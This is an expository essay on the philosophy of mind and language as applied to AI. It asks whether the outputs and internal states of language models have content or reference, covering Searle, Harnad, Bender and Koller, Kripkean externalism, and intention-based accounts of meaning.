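# Attributing content to AI systems: what could make a machine's states be about anything

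## What does it mean to say that a machine's state is about something?

To attribute content to an AI system is to treat something it produces, or something inside it, as being about the world. People do this constantly. A user reads the word "Paris" in a chatbot's reply and takes the sentence to be about the city. An engineer describes a pattern of numbers inside a chess program as representing a threatened queen. Philosophers want to know what facts, if any, make such descriptions true. They have asked the same question about words, thoughts and brain states for more than a century, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a new kind of case.

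A state that is about something has a property called aboutness, or intentionality. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, defined it as the feature by which certain mental states "are directed at or about objects and states of affairs in the world". The word is a little misleading, because intentionality in this sense has nothing special to do with intending. A belief that it is raining has it just as much as a plan to go out does.

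When someone writes "Paris is the capital of France" in a notebook, the ink marks are the vehicle, the physical item that carries the meaning. The word "Paris" refers to a city. Reference is the relation between a word, or some other state, and the thing it picks out. The whole sentence has a content, which is usually given by stating the condition under which the sentence is true, here that Paris is the capital of France. A French sentence with the same content would be a different vehicle. A vehicle also doesn't have to be made of words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observe in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a map of Paris arguably refers to the city too.

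Content involves more than reference, since two phrases can refer to the same things but differ in content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Suppose that every animal with a heart also has kidneys, and vice versa. Then "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" pick out the same animals, yet someone can believe that all animals with hearts have hearts and have no opinion about their kidneys.

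In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe Lucie, who applies online for a mortgage. A neural network called SmartCredit takes in a list of about 100,000 numbers describing her finances and social media accounts and outputs the number 550. The bank turns her down. The vehicle is the "550" on the screen, and its content, as the bank reads it, is that Lucie is a poor credit risk.

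### What "550" means and what makes it mean that

When Lucie asks what the number means, the bank can tell her, but the bank struggles to explain what makes it mean that. It can show her the network, which has ten layers of 128 artificial neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections, but nothing in the arithmetic has any obvious bearing on credit. So the bank turns to how the network was trained. Programmers ran it on millions of old cases in which a human assessor had given someone a credit score, and the program adjusted its own weights to bring its outputs closer to the assessors' scores. With other data, the same starting network could have become a program for estimating people's political affiliation. That makes training history a natural candidate for what gives "550" its meaning. It doesn't prove that training history gives the number its meaning, because different training would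 also have produced different weights, and perhaps those are what matter.

Lucie's two questions correspond to a standard division in the philosophy of language, which García-Carpintero, in *Foundational Semantics I*, traces to David Kaplan and Robert Stalnaker. For Stalnaker, a descriptive semantic theory assigns meanings to the expressions of a language and explains how the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts, but it doesn't explain why that assignment is the right one. A foundational theory addresses that question, which is about "what the facts are that give expressions their semantic values". Kaplan calls the foundational inquiry metasemantics. His example is Pig Latin, the children's code in which "ohsnay" means snow. It is a semantic fact that the word has this meaning, but the explanation of why it does belongs to history or sociology.

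Saying what something means is different from explaining what makes it mean that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with table manners. An anthropologist can describe a community's manners, and can also ask what makes those manners, rather than others, the ones in force there. Similarly, two philosophers can agree that "Paris" in a chatbot's answer means Paris but disagree about why, with one pointing to the training text and the other to the chatbot's users.

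Semantics and metasemantics have different roles, but it is not always obvious which of them a particular fact belongs to. For example, uses of "she" normally refer to someone female. As García-Carpintero explains, some theorists make that condition part of the word's meaning, while others treat it as one of the facts that determine which person a given use refers to.

### Original and derived content

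The ink in the notebook is about Paris only because people use English words in a certain way. Derived content is content that an item has only because someone interprets it or uses it in this way. A state has original content if it is about something without anyone interpreting it. Human thoughts are the usual example, since a belief that it is raining does not need a reader to be about rain.

Many sceptics about machines grant that they have derived content but deny that they have original content. Searle argued that whatever aboutness a computer seems to have belongs to the people who write its programs, feed it inputs and read its outputs. On that view, "550" is about Lucie's credit in the same way that a figure in a paper ledger would be.

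Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic meaning, which draws the line in a slightly different place. They count a sentence that a person utters as intrinsically meaningful because it gets its meaning from the speaker's own thoughts, not from an outside interpreter. Words that ants accidentally trace in the sand have only extrinsic meaning. If a model's internal states had original content, its sentences might likewise take their content from those states, and a user could then misread the model much as people misread each other. This issue doesn't arise for a photocopier, because a human author wrote the text it copies, whereas language models mostly produce sentences that nobody has written before.

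Original content can depend on a system's surroundings. On externalist views, content depends partly on facts outside the system, such as its causes, history or community. A state could get its content from events long ago and still not need anyone to interpret it now.

### Why error has to be possible

Fire causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire. But when a theatre's smoke machine sets off a panic, the people running for the exits wrongly believe there is a fire, while the smoke itself is not wrong about anything. Beliefs, sentences and maps can misrepresent, meaning that their content can be false or inaccurate on some occasion. A theory of content has to explain how this is possible, because otherwise it fails to distinguish representations from mere effects.

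If a state represents whatever reliably causes it, it can never be wrong. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) illustrates this with a frog that has a neural state triggered by flies and occasionally by bees. The state seems to represent flies and to be mistaken when a bee triggers it. But because bees are also among its causes, the theory implies that it represents flies-or-bees, and so is correct in both cases. The same reasoning applies to every apparent mistake. To allow for error, a theory needs a way to determine which of a state's causes it represents. Most naturalistic theories appeal to the state's function, meaning what it is supposed to respond to rather than everything that triggers it.

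SmartCredit has a version of the frog's problem. Its training rewarded agreement with human assessors, so "550" could mean that Lucie is unlikely to repay or that an assessor would have given her 550. Suppose the assessors were prejudiced against people like Lucie, who is in fact a safe borrower. The network is then wrong if its output is about repayment, but right if it is about what an assessor would have decided. Judging whether the network is wrong about Lucie therefore requires a view on what its output means.

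Both parties to this dispute assume that "550" has some content, and they disagree about which content it has. Whether a state has any content at all is a separate question. When Lucie points to one neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its output of 13,483 means, the bank answers this separate question by replying that the output means nothing by itself, because it is one step in a large calculation. Some philosophical theories address only whether something has content. Verificationism, for example, holds that a sentence is meaningful only if experience could in some sense verify it as true or false, but it doesn't specify what a meaningful sentence means. The sceptics discussed below mostly argue that a machine's states have no content. Much of the more recent work is about which content they have.

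### How language models work, in brief

A language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, each a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a long series of layers, each of which recalculates them. Most language models use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the vector for "it" comes to carry information about "class". The vectors that a layer computes for a given input are its activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer does its calculation, stay the same after training. At the end, the network gives a probability for every token that might come next. To write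 a sentence, it picks one, adds it to the text and runs again.

Training has two stages. In pre-training the network works through an enormous body of text, often trillions of words, and at each point it estimates

P(token *i* | token 1, token 2, …, token *i* − 1),

the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. An algorithm then nudges the weights so that the token which really came next would have received a higher probability. The result continues text very well but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, engineers train it further on examples of good responses and on people's rankings of its answers, and they also train many recent models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

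The training objective alone cannot settle whether a language model represents anything. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model cannot represent anything because it only ever predicts tokens. This inference ignores post-training, and it mistakes the target that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does as a result. Rejecting the inference does not establish that models represent anything.

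Much of the philosophical literature concerns models whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text. The leading systems of 2026 also take images as input, and they work as agents that run searches, operate software and act on the results. An argument that depends on a model having only text may therefore be sound but not apply to the systems most people now use.

### Sentences, activations and beliefs

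When someone claims that a model "represents" Paris, the claim could be about the sentences the model puts out, the activations inside it, or the beliefs and desires that people ascribe to the system as a whole. Millière and Buckner are right to treat these separately, because a conclusion about one does not carry over to the others. A tourist who reads a Finnish sentence aloud from a phrasebook says something with a definite content without necessarily believing it. Conversely, cells early in the visual system respond to edges, and many neuroscientists and philosophers hold that they represent edges, even though the cells produce no sentences and the animal may have no beliefs about edges.

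Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, deny that if an AI system's output looks like English, it follows that the output means what an English speaker would mean by it. If a system prints "Lucie is high risk", we can't take for granted that the output means that Lucie is high risk. That conclusion needs an argument, and a controversial one.

A model's activations are lists of several thousand numbers, and inspecting them doesn't reveal what they represent, or whether they represent anything. Researchers have to find candidate representations by experiment, and then decide what would count as evidence that an activation stands for one thing rather than another.

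Belief is the most demanding case. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle took this as a reason to reject the theory that led McCarthy to say so. He argued that beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational, and that a thermostat can't have states like these. One can agree with Searle about belief and still think that the position of the thermostat's switch represents the temperature in some less demanding sense.

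### The Chinese Room

Searle disputed enthusiasts' claim that programs such as Roger Schank's at Yale literally understood the short stories they answered questions about. Told that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he did not eat it. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English for matching symbols to other symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules and passes symbols back. Unknown to him, the symbols he receives are a story and questions about it, and the symbols he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything that a computer running the program does but understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running the program is not enough for understanding.

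One reply to Searle was that the man is only a part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, understands. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he would still understand nothing. Another reply put the computer inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that the man would not know they came from a camera.

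Searle also drew a conclusion about content, that the symbols have a syntax but no semantics. The thought experiment supports this less well than his conclusion about understanding. It relies on what the man can report, which is poor evidence about what the states inside him represent, as the edge-detecting cells show. Searle's answer to the robot reply has the same weakness. If a symbol is about hamburgers because hamburgers in front of the camera cause it, it doesn't matter that the man doesn't know about the camera. Searle's central claim is also narrower than people often assume. He held that no program is sufficient by itself, but he accepted that some machines think, because brains are machines. Someone who believes that content comes from causes or history can accept the claim about programs in full and add that a running system always has causes and a history.

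### The dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, moved the discussion from understanding to meaning. Suppose you had to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each string of shapes you looked up would lead only to more shapes, never to what any of them mean. This would be very hard if Chinese were your second language, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something like it because they already have a language and experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible if Chinese were your first language, and a purely symbolic computer is in the position of the first-language learner. The symbol grounding problem is how the meanings of the system's symbols could belong to the system itself rather than being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

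Harnad proposed tying elementary symbols to the senses. For example, a system would keep analogue copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, and would learn to pick out the features that reliably distinguish horses from everything else. "Horse" would name the resulting category, and further symbols could then be defined by descriptions that use the elementary ones. He thought neural networks were well suited to learning the features.

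Harnad also held that neural networks are not symbol systems in his strict sense, so his problem does not apply to language models exactly as he stated it. Coelho Mollo and Millière restate it for vectors. A language model's vectors are not arbitrary in the way Harnad's symbols were, because training places words that occur in similar contexts close together. But this closeness is still a relation among vectors, and it does not obviously connect any of them to something in the world, such as a horse.

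### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the best-known version of the worry for language models. Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use expression *e* to evoke intent *i*. Intents concern things outside language. They argue that a system trained only on expressions has nothing to learn the pairing from, however much text it is given.

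In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and can only send back something like the praise B used to give. Later, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would be found out at this point. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the bear problem.

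Contrary to the prediction, later models give sensible answers to practical questions of this kind, including ones about catapults made from coconuts. This seriously weakens Bender and Koller's claim that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, a failure they treated as a sign that the system lacked a connection to the world. Their claim about meaning does not strictly depend on that failure, and Coelho Mollo and Millière, who reject the sceptical conclusion, retell the story so that the castaways never notice the switch. Many people will still feel that the octopus means nothing by "coconut". But the argument has lost its empirical support and now rests on that intuition and on a definition that ties meaning to communicative intent from the start.

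Bender and Koller also limited their argument to systems trained only to predict strings. They allowed that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from text paired with photographs, or from tasks in which people have marked how one piece of text bears on another. They accepted that a large collection of computer code contains some of what a learner would need, because programmers include tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, though only a learner equipped to recognise those tests could use them. Post-training and image input plausibly put most current systems outside the argument's scope, or at least make them borderline cases.

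### Five senses of "grounding"

All of these worries get described as worries about grounding, and the word has several uses. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five.

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | The word "dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations | "Football" and representations of kicking a ball or seeing a pitch |
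| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" with "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | One speaker's interpretation and another's | Asking someone to rephrase a garbled remark |
| Epistemic | Words and a store of recorded facts | A medical program that looks up rules to suggest a diagnosis |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues by elimination that only referential grounding answers the sceptic. Relational grounding links words only to other words, as a dictionary does, though that may be enough for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. A database doesn't help without an explanation of what its entries are about, and two speakers can only settle on a shared interpretation if their own states already have content. More surprisingly, sensorimotor grounding, which was Harnad's solution, also falls short. Linking the word "horse" to a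 stored image of a horse links one representation to another, and leaves unexplained what makes the image an image of horses. So adding a camera to a language model does not by itself solve the problem. The paper proposes that training can ground a model's internal states by giving them the function of tracking features of the world.

Harnad can reply that horses cause the patterns on the sensors, so the chain does end in the world. That seems right, but the reply relies on the causal link, and text has causes too. People who had seen horses wrote much of what language models learn from, so horses are causally connected to the models, though indirectly, through what people saw and wrote.

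## Can a machine's words inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text?

A language model's indirect causal link to horses can make its word "horse" refer to horses only if reference can be passed along such links. In the 1970s several philosophers argued that people pass reference to each other this way all the time, and that speakers often refer to things they have never met and could not recognise. Their work founded the externalist tradition in the philosophy of language. The most direct defence of the claim that a chatbot's words refer extends that tradition from people to machines.

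### Names, trees and arthritis

On an older view, which philosophers usually trace to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers by way of a description. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* describes the view roughly as follows. Competent users of a name associate it with some description, and the name refers to whatever uniquely or best fits that description. Anyone who uses the name must therefore know something that distinguishes its bearer from everyone else.

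Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that ordinary speakers often know nothing that singles out the person they name. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist, which is also true of Murray Gell-Mann, yet when they say "Feynman" they refer to Feynman. Kripke's explanation begins with parents who name a baby. They talk about the child to friends, other people pick up the name, and it spreads "from link to link as if by a chain". A speaker at the far end refers to Feynman because the chain leads back to him, even if they can't remember where the name came from.

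Someone has to fix the reference at the start of the chain, either by pointing at the thing named or by stipulating that the name applies to whatever fits a certain description. Speakers then pass the name on, but Kripke added that a person who picks it up must intend to use it with the same reference as the person it came from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. Kripke thought that words for natural kinds work in much the same way, with the reference of "gold", for example, fixed by samples of the metal.

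Hilary Putnam pointed out that speakers rely on experts for what some of their words refer to. Most people can't tell an elm from a beech, and they may believe exactly the same things about both. Yet if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so their word "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour: a few people can tell the trees apart, and everyone else defers to them. His best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers, which its inhabitants call "water", is a compound XYZ instead of H₂O. Before chemistry developed, speakers on the two planets had matching beliefs about what they drank, but the word "water" referred to a different liquid on each.

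Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts. In his example, a man who has had arthritis for years comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is a disease of the joints, and he accepts the correction. He had a false belief about arthritis. Burge then changed only the community, imagining the same man, with the same bodily history, among people who also use "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. There, the belief he expresses with those words is true, and it is not about arthritis.

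### Luke and the language model

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this tradition to language models. They use the example of Luke, a student who first learns of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano from a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. The article is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke repeats the claim in a text message, and his message is false. It can only be false if his word "Peano" refers to Peano, since the same claim about Gödel would be true. Luke therefore refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about him is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, they would not have said anything true or false.

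The argument about language models then goes as follows.

1. A speaker can refer to something without any experience of it, any ability to recognise it or any true belief of substance about it.
2. Such a speaker's word refers because the speaker belongs to a speech community whose use of the word traces back to that thing.
3. The text that a model learns from comes from such a community, so the model's inputs are strings with histories of referential use, not bare shapes.
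4. A model's lack of experience, recognition and true belief therefore does not prevent its words from referring.
5. If the model belongs to the speech community in the relevant sense, its word "Peano" refers to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen can accept Bender and Koller's claim about what a system can learn from form, because on their view a word's history can determine its reference even if the user has no access to that history. Luke, for example, is mistaken about what his word refers to, but its history still determines the referent.

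Mandelkern and Linzen think models appear to belong to the speech community, since chatbots converse in ordinary ways, but they do not claim to have shown this. Membership might require drawing some of the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but language models learn connections between words better than anything else. Mandelkern and Linzen also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. If Izzy learned to converse, most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation does not rule out reference. But readers may count Izzy as a speaker because he is a person who can ask to leave the chamber, so the example is weaker evidence that models belong to the community.

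### Does every link need an intention?

Kripke's condition on passing a name along is an obvious difficulty. The philosopher Fintan Mallory objects that even if a causal chain connects a chatbot's output to its training text, the chatbot does not establish that chain by intentionally repeating anything.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that some intentions are more demanding than others. Reference can't require speakers to intend to pick out whatever fits their beliefs, because Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. Nor can it require explicit thoughts about one's speech community, because small children don't have them. An implicit intention to follow the community's use is a more plausible requirement, and they leave open whether models can have one.

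Koch tries to do without intentions altogether, and assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. He separates picking up a name from using it later. People mostly use names automatically, so later uses require only that the speaker does not intend to depart from the earlier use. A system with no intentions trivially meets that requirement. Picking up a name takes more, because something has to ensure continuity between other people's past uses and one's own future ones. Koch argues that training does for a language model what an intention does for people here, because developers build the model to go on using words as its training text uses them. Kripke required the intention in order to exclude people who knowingly change a name's use, so a system that can't do that doesn't need the intention.

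This seems right about the purpose of Kripke's condition, but training does not guarantee that a name keeps its old reference. If a user tells a chatbot about a pet aardvark called Napoleon, the chatbot will use "Napoleon" for the aardvark. Koch allows that a model can pick up a name from a user within a chat, so he can say that this use of the name belongs to the user's chain. Something must then determine which chain a use continues. In people this is plausibly an intention, and in a model it would have to be the surrounding text and how the model responds to it.

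Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, thinks Koch is too quick to drop intentions as a requirement for reference. Most intentions are implicit, like those that guide walking, and if a speaker sincerely denied intending to refer to anyone with "Barack Obama", we would doubt that she had referred to him. Green's own argument that models produce meaningful output doesn't depend on whether they have such intentions. A person who knows no Swahili can utter "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog barks") with some sensitivity to which word is the noun and which is the verb. J. L. Austin called this a phatic act, and Green argues that the words keep their usual meaning in it, which is why people can say something true without knowing what they are saying. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so they perform phatic acts too. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish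 reference in LLMs?*, defends the Kripkean account and objects to this alternative.

Green's condition has the advantage of covering words such as "not" and "all", which don't obviously refer to anything. But sensitivity to grammar can't explain why "mbwa" refers to dogs and not to cats. To explain that, Green relies on the word's meaning in Swahili, which applies only if the machine's output counts as Swahili. The next section discusses whether all literal meaning depends on communicative intentions.

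### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history is not enough to ground its reference without intentions. He calls the view that a word's natural history grounds its reference "naïve externalism", and he tests it with a theory of explanation on which explaining why something is so means explaining why it is so rather than otherwise. Suppose that John had syphilis and developed paresis, a late effect of the disease, while his friends José and Maryan had neither. Untreated syphilis leads to paresis in only about one case in ten, but John's syphilis still explains why he developed paresis and they did not.

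The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O and not XYZ, since there was no XYZ in that history. But it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not oxygen, because whenever people have used "water" in the presence of H₂O, oxygen has been present too. An original naming ceremony would have the same problem. Appealing to chemists doesn't easily settle the matter either, because they also ask for glasses of tap water, and even in the laboratory the purity they have in mind varies with the experiment. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to exactly the right uses, and Ostertag doubts that a theory can explain how they do so without mentioning anyone's beliefs or abilities.

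Ostertag has shown that a bare causal chain does not fix reference. This is a weaker objection to the idea that models inherit reference, because a model does not have to fix the reference of "water" from scratch. If human speakers already refer to H₂O and not to oxygen, for whatever reason, then a model that takes over their word also takes over its reference. The remaining problem is what counts as taking over a word, which Kripke thought required an intention. Ostertag concludes that models' words could in principle refer if models can have referential intentions or if deference is not essential to reference, but he has doubts about both conditions. Koch in effect offers another possibility, that training provides a substitute for deference.

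### Which words have the right kind of history?

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept that, given externalism, Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion follows for a narrow class of words, but they deny that it generalises. Every word has a history of use, but the history of "democracy" or "love" does not lead back to an object someone could have pointed at. "Here" and "now" depend on where and when the speaker is, and a language model has no obvious location. Whom "us" and "them" refer to often depends on what the speaker intends.

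Following work by Christian Nimtz and Sally Haslanger, Koch extends the account to all "paradigm terms", words that apply to whatever is of the same type as certain actual samples. "Water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples, and "money" and "point guard" (a position in basketball) plausibly work similarly. Words such as "here" do not, so a theory of inherited reference needs supplementing for a large part of the language.

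Baggio and Murphy object, more basically, that words don't refer at all. On their internalist view, people use words to refer, and a word's meaning is something like an instruction to a speaker's cognitive systems. Luke's message and the ants' trail, on this account, give a reader exactly the same data, and the reader treats them differently because of what happens in the reader's own mind. But a reader who took the ants' trail for a message would be mistaken, so the two must differ in something besides the reader's reaction. That difference may lie in Luke's intention rather than in his word's history.

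Denying that a chatbot's words refer also creates a problem, which Baggio and Murphy recognise. If "Peano" in its output picks out nobody, the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna" is false only as some reader interprets it, and it becomes hard to make sense of checking chatbots for accuracy. Baggio and Murphy suggest that the output could still be about Peano, in that it has the subject matter it would have had if a human had written it. But it is hard to see how this could make the sentence false unless something in the sentence picks out Peano, and if something does, their proposal is close to inherited reference.

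### Borrowing from a language that already exists

Mallory's objection assumes that using a word meaningfully requires a suitable mental state. But a word has a meaning in a public language before any particular speaker uses it, so using it meaningfully may require less than having a thought with the same content. The work of Gareth Evans and Ruth Millikan suggests two ways to develop this idea.

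Evans thought Kripke had described the wrong causal connection. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding, though nobody intended the change. In his early work, Evans held that a name refers to the main causal source of the information speakers associate with it. Koch adapts this to models by treating statistics about the words surrounding a name as the model's counterpart of that information. Those statistics come from what people wrote, so they have the same source as the writers' information.

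In his later work Evans distinguished two roles in the practice of using a name. Producers have dealings with the name's bearer, can recognise it, and add new information to the practice. Consumers only take up information that others have supplied. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we still refer to Aristotle. A model trained only on text can be a consumer in the same way, since it has absorbed much of what people say about Aristotle. This preserves part of the sceptic's point, because the model's use of names depends entirely on people who encountered the things named. A system with a camera or live data might become a producer for some names. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly to settle which practice they are taking part in when several things share a name. A version of his account for machines therefore needs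 some other way to settle whether "Paris" refers to the city in France or the one in Texas.

Millikan's theory requires even less of the individual speaker. She holds that people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and that this history gives the word its function. A particular use belongs to the word's lineage if that function helps explain why the word was reproduced on that occasion. The function helps explain a language model's output, though not the ants' trail, because the model produces "Peano" where it does as a result of patterns left by people who used the name to talk about Peano. But this explanation involves a statistical analysis of an enormous body of text, which is very unlike a speaker's reason for choosing a word, and defenders of this approach have to hold that the difference doesn't matter.

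### Libraries, photocopiers and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine a view they call bibliotechnism, which they develop from the work of the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, language models transmit human knowledge, as libraries and printing presses do, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Their words can have only derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet. The same word on a photocopy of the page also refers to him because it comes from the original, even if the wind blew the page into the photocopier.

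Most of a model's sentences are new, however, so copying can't explain what they mean. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that picks single words at random from its data. Each word refers, as a photocopied word would, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the order of the words is an accident. Their second program replaces the names in an existing sentence, and so might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of its input.

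They argue that a model has to preserve intelligibility, meaning that someone could understand the sentence in line with the conventions of the language. Grammar is not enough, since some grammatical sentences are gibberish. A model is sensitive to intelligibility if it reliably produces intelligible text after learning from intelligible text, and would produce gibberish after learning from gibberish. Language models pass this rough test. The account also answers Baggio and Murphy's objection that models process fragments such as "motion" and "lessness", which are not the kinds of thing that have histories of reference. Even a program that worked letter by letter could copy meaningful words if it were sensitive to the fact that the letters in its data formed words.

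New names are a more serious problem for the idea that a model inherits reference from its training text. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction of 1794. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody in the training data had used it for him, so the model can't have inherited the name's reference. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of text characters and names its parts. No earlier writer could have referred to those parts by any name, because they did not exist yet.

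Kripke allowed that a description can fix a name's reference, so "Marion Starlight" might refer through a description in words whose reference the model did inherit. But much of the description also fits Louis-Antoine de Saint-Just, Robespierre's colleague on the Committee, who was guillotined on the same day. If the name refers to Robespierre and not to Saint-Just, something other than the description has to determine that. With a human writer, it would be whom the writer had in mind. A defender of the library view could also say that nothing determines which man the name refers to, but would then have to deny that the name definitely refers.

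The library view can appeal to human intentions other than those behind the training text, but Lederman and Mahowald argue against each option. Human feedback during post-training can't be essential, because models without it would still perform the task well enough to have the same claim to meaning. Appealing to the developers' intentions gives odd results if one team builds a model as a chatbot and another builds the same model only to measure the probabilities of sentences. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch whose subtitle mentions "design intention", denies that models belong to human chains of communication but holds that their outputs can still be true or false. A view based on designers' intentions would have to deal with the case of the two teams. The user's intentions seem unnecessary, since a randomly generated prompt could by chance contain the same request.

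The reader's intentions are the most promising option, but relying on them could count too many things as meaningful. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rain, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not be speaking English. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models may have beliefs and intentions after all, on a theory that ascribes such states wherever they explain behaviour well. The case against the library view is only as strong as the judgement that the new names refer. That judgement is fairly secure for the parts of the picture, where the model's use of the names shows which part each one labels, but less so for Marion Starlight.

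### Words that refer and states that may not

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models can inherit reference but argues that this doesn't explain how they work. A chain of uses connects "Paris" to the city, but it doesn't explain how a model distinguishes the French capital from the town in Texas, or how it uses the relevant facts in one conversation and leaves them out of another. Rhee proposes that people refer using "referential profiles", structured sets of descriptions, memories, inferences, social uses and habits of correction that let a word pick something out in context. Models lack human memories and perceptions, but on this view training turns the traces that human profiles leave in text into relations among weights and activations. As indirect evidence, Rhee notes that researchers have found internal features that respond to particular people and places.

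Profiles would help with the difficulty that Koch's account left, since they describe what in a model could connect a use of "Napoleon" to the emperor in one chat and to the aardvark in another. But a pattern of activation can help select the right word without being about anything. Similarly, a photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare although no state of the photocopier represents him.

Baggio and Murphy mention a model that was trained only on ant trails that accidentally spell out English sentences, but is as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. Suppose the two models even have identical weights. An externalist should then say that "Peano" refers to Peano in one model's output and to nobody in the other's, although both models perform the same computation. If the history of the training text also gave content to the activations, the activations would differ in content too, despite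 playing the same role in the computation. Some theories of mental content allow such differences, but they need a reason to assign content to the activations in the first place, and the history of the output words does not supply one.

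## Do a machine's sentences need intentions behind them to mean anything?

Kripke held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do, and defenders of inherited reference have looked for something in a model that could stand in for this intention. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that nothing can. They claim that a sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that language models can't have those intentions. They conclude that a chatbot's sentences mean nothing, however useful they are.

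The emphasis on intentions goes back to Paul Grice, who in 1957 analysed what it is for a speaker to mean something. Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* breaks the analysis into three parts. The speaker intends an audience to respond in some way, such as by coming to believe that there is a fire, intends the audience to recognise this intention, and intends that recognition to be part of why they respond. On this analysis, someone who shouts "Fire!" because of a nervous tic means nothing by it, even if everyone runs. Grice's analysis concerns what a speaker means, which can differ from what the speaker's sentence means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's thesis is about what the sentence means, and it requires simpler intentions than Grice's analysis does.

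### Bats, glasses and boots

Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a small flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually the kind of bat used in sports, and everyone else can see this, so they take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, the literal meaning of her sentence depends on what she had in mind, even though the only reasonable interpretation for her listeners would make it true.

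Pronouns raise a similar problem. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" most naturally means that Maya was wearing Maya's glasses. But if we know that Sita needs red glasses to see anything far away, we will take "she" to mean Sita. Either woman could also have borrowed the other's glasses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only a speaker's intention can select one of these readings, so if a model produced the two sentences, there would be no fact about who was wearing whose glasses. They think "Malik is quite tall" also needs an intention, to settle whom Malik is being compared with. If he is five years old and 130 cm tall, the sentence is true compared with other five-year-olds but false compared with people in general.

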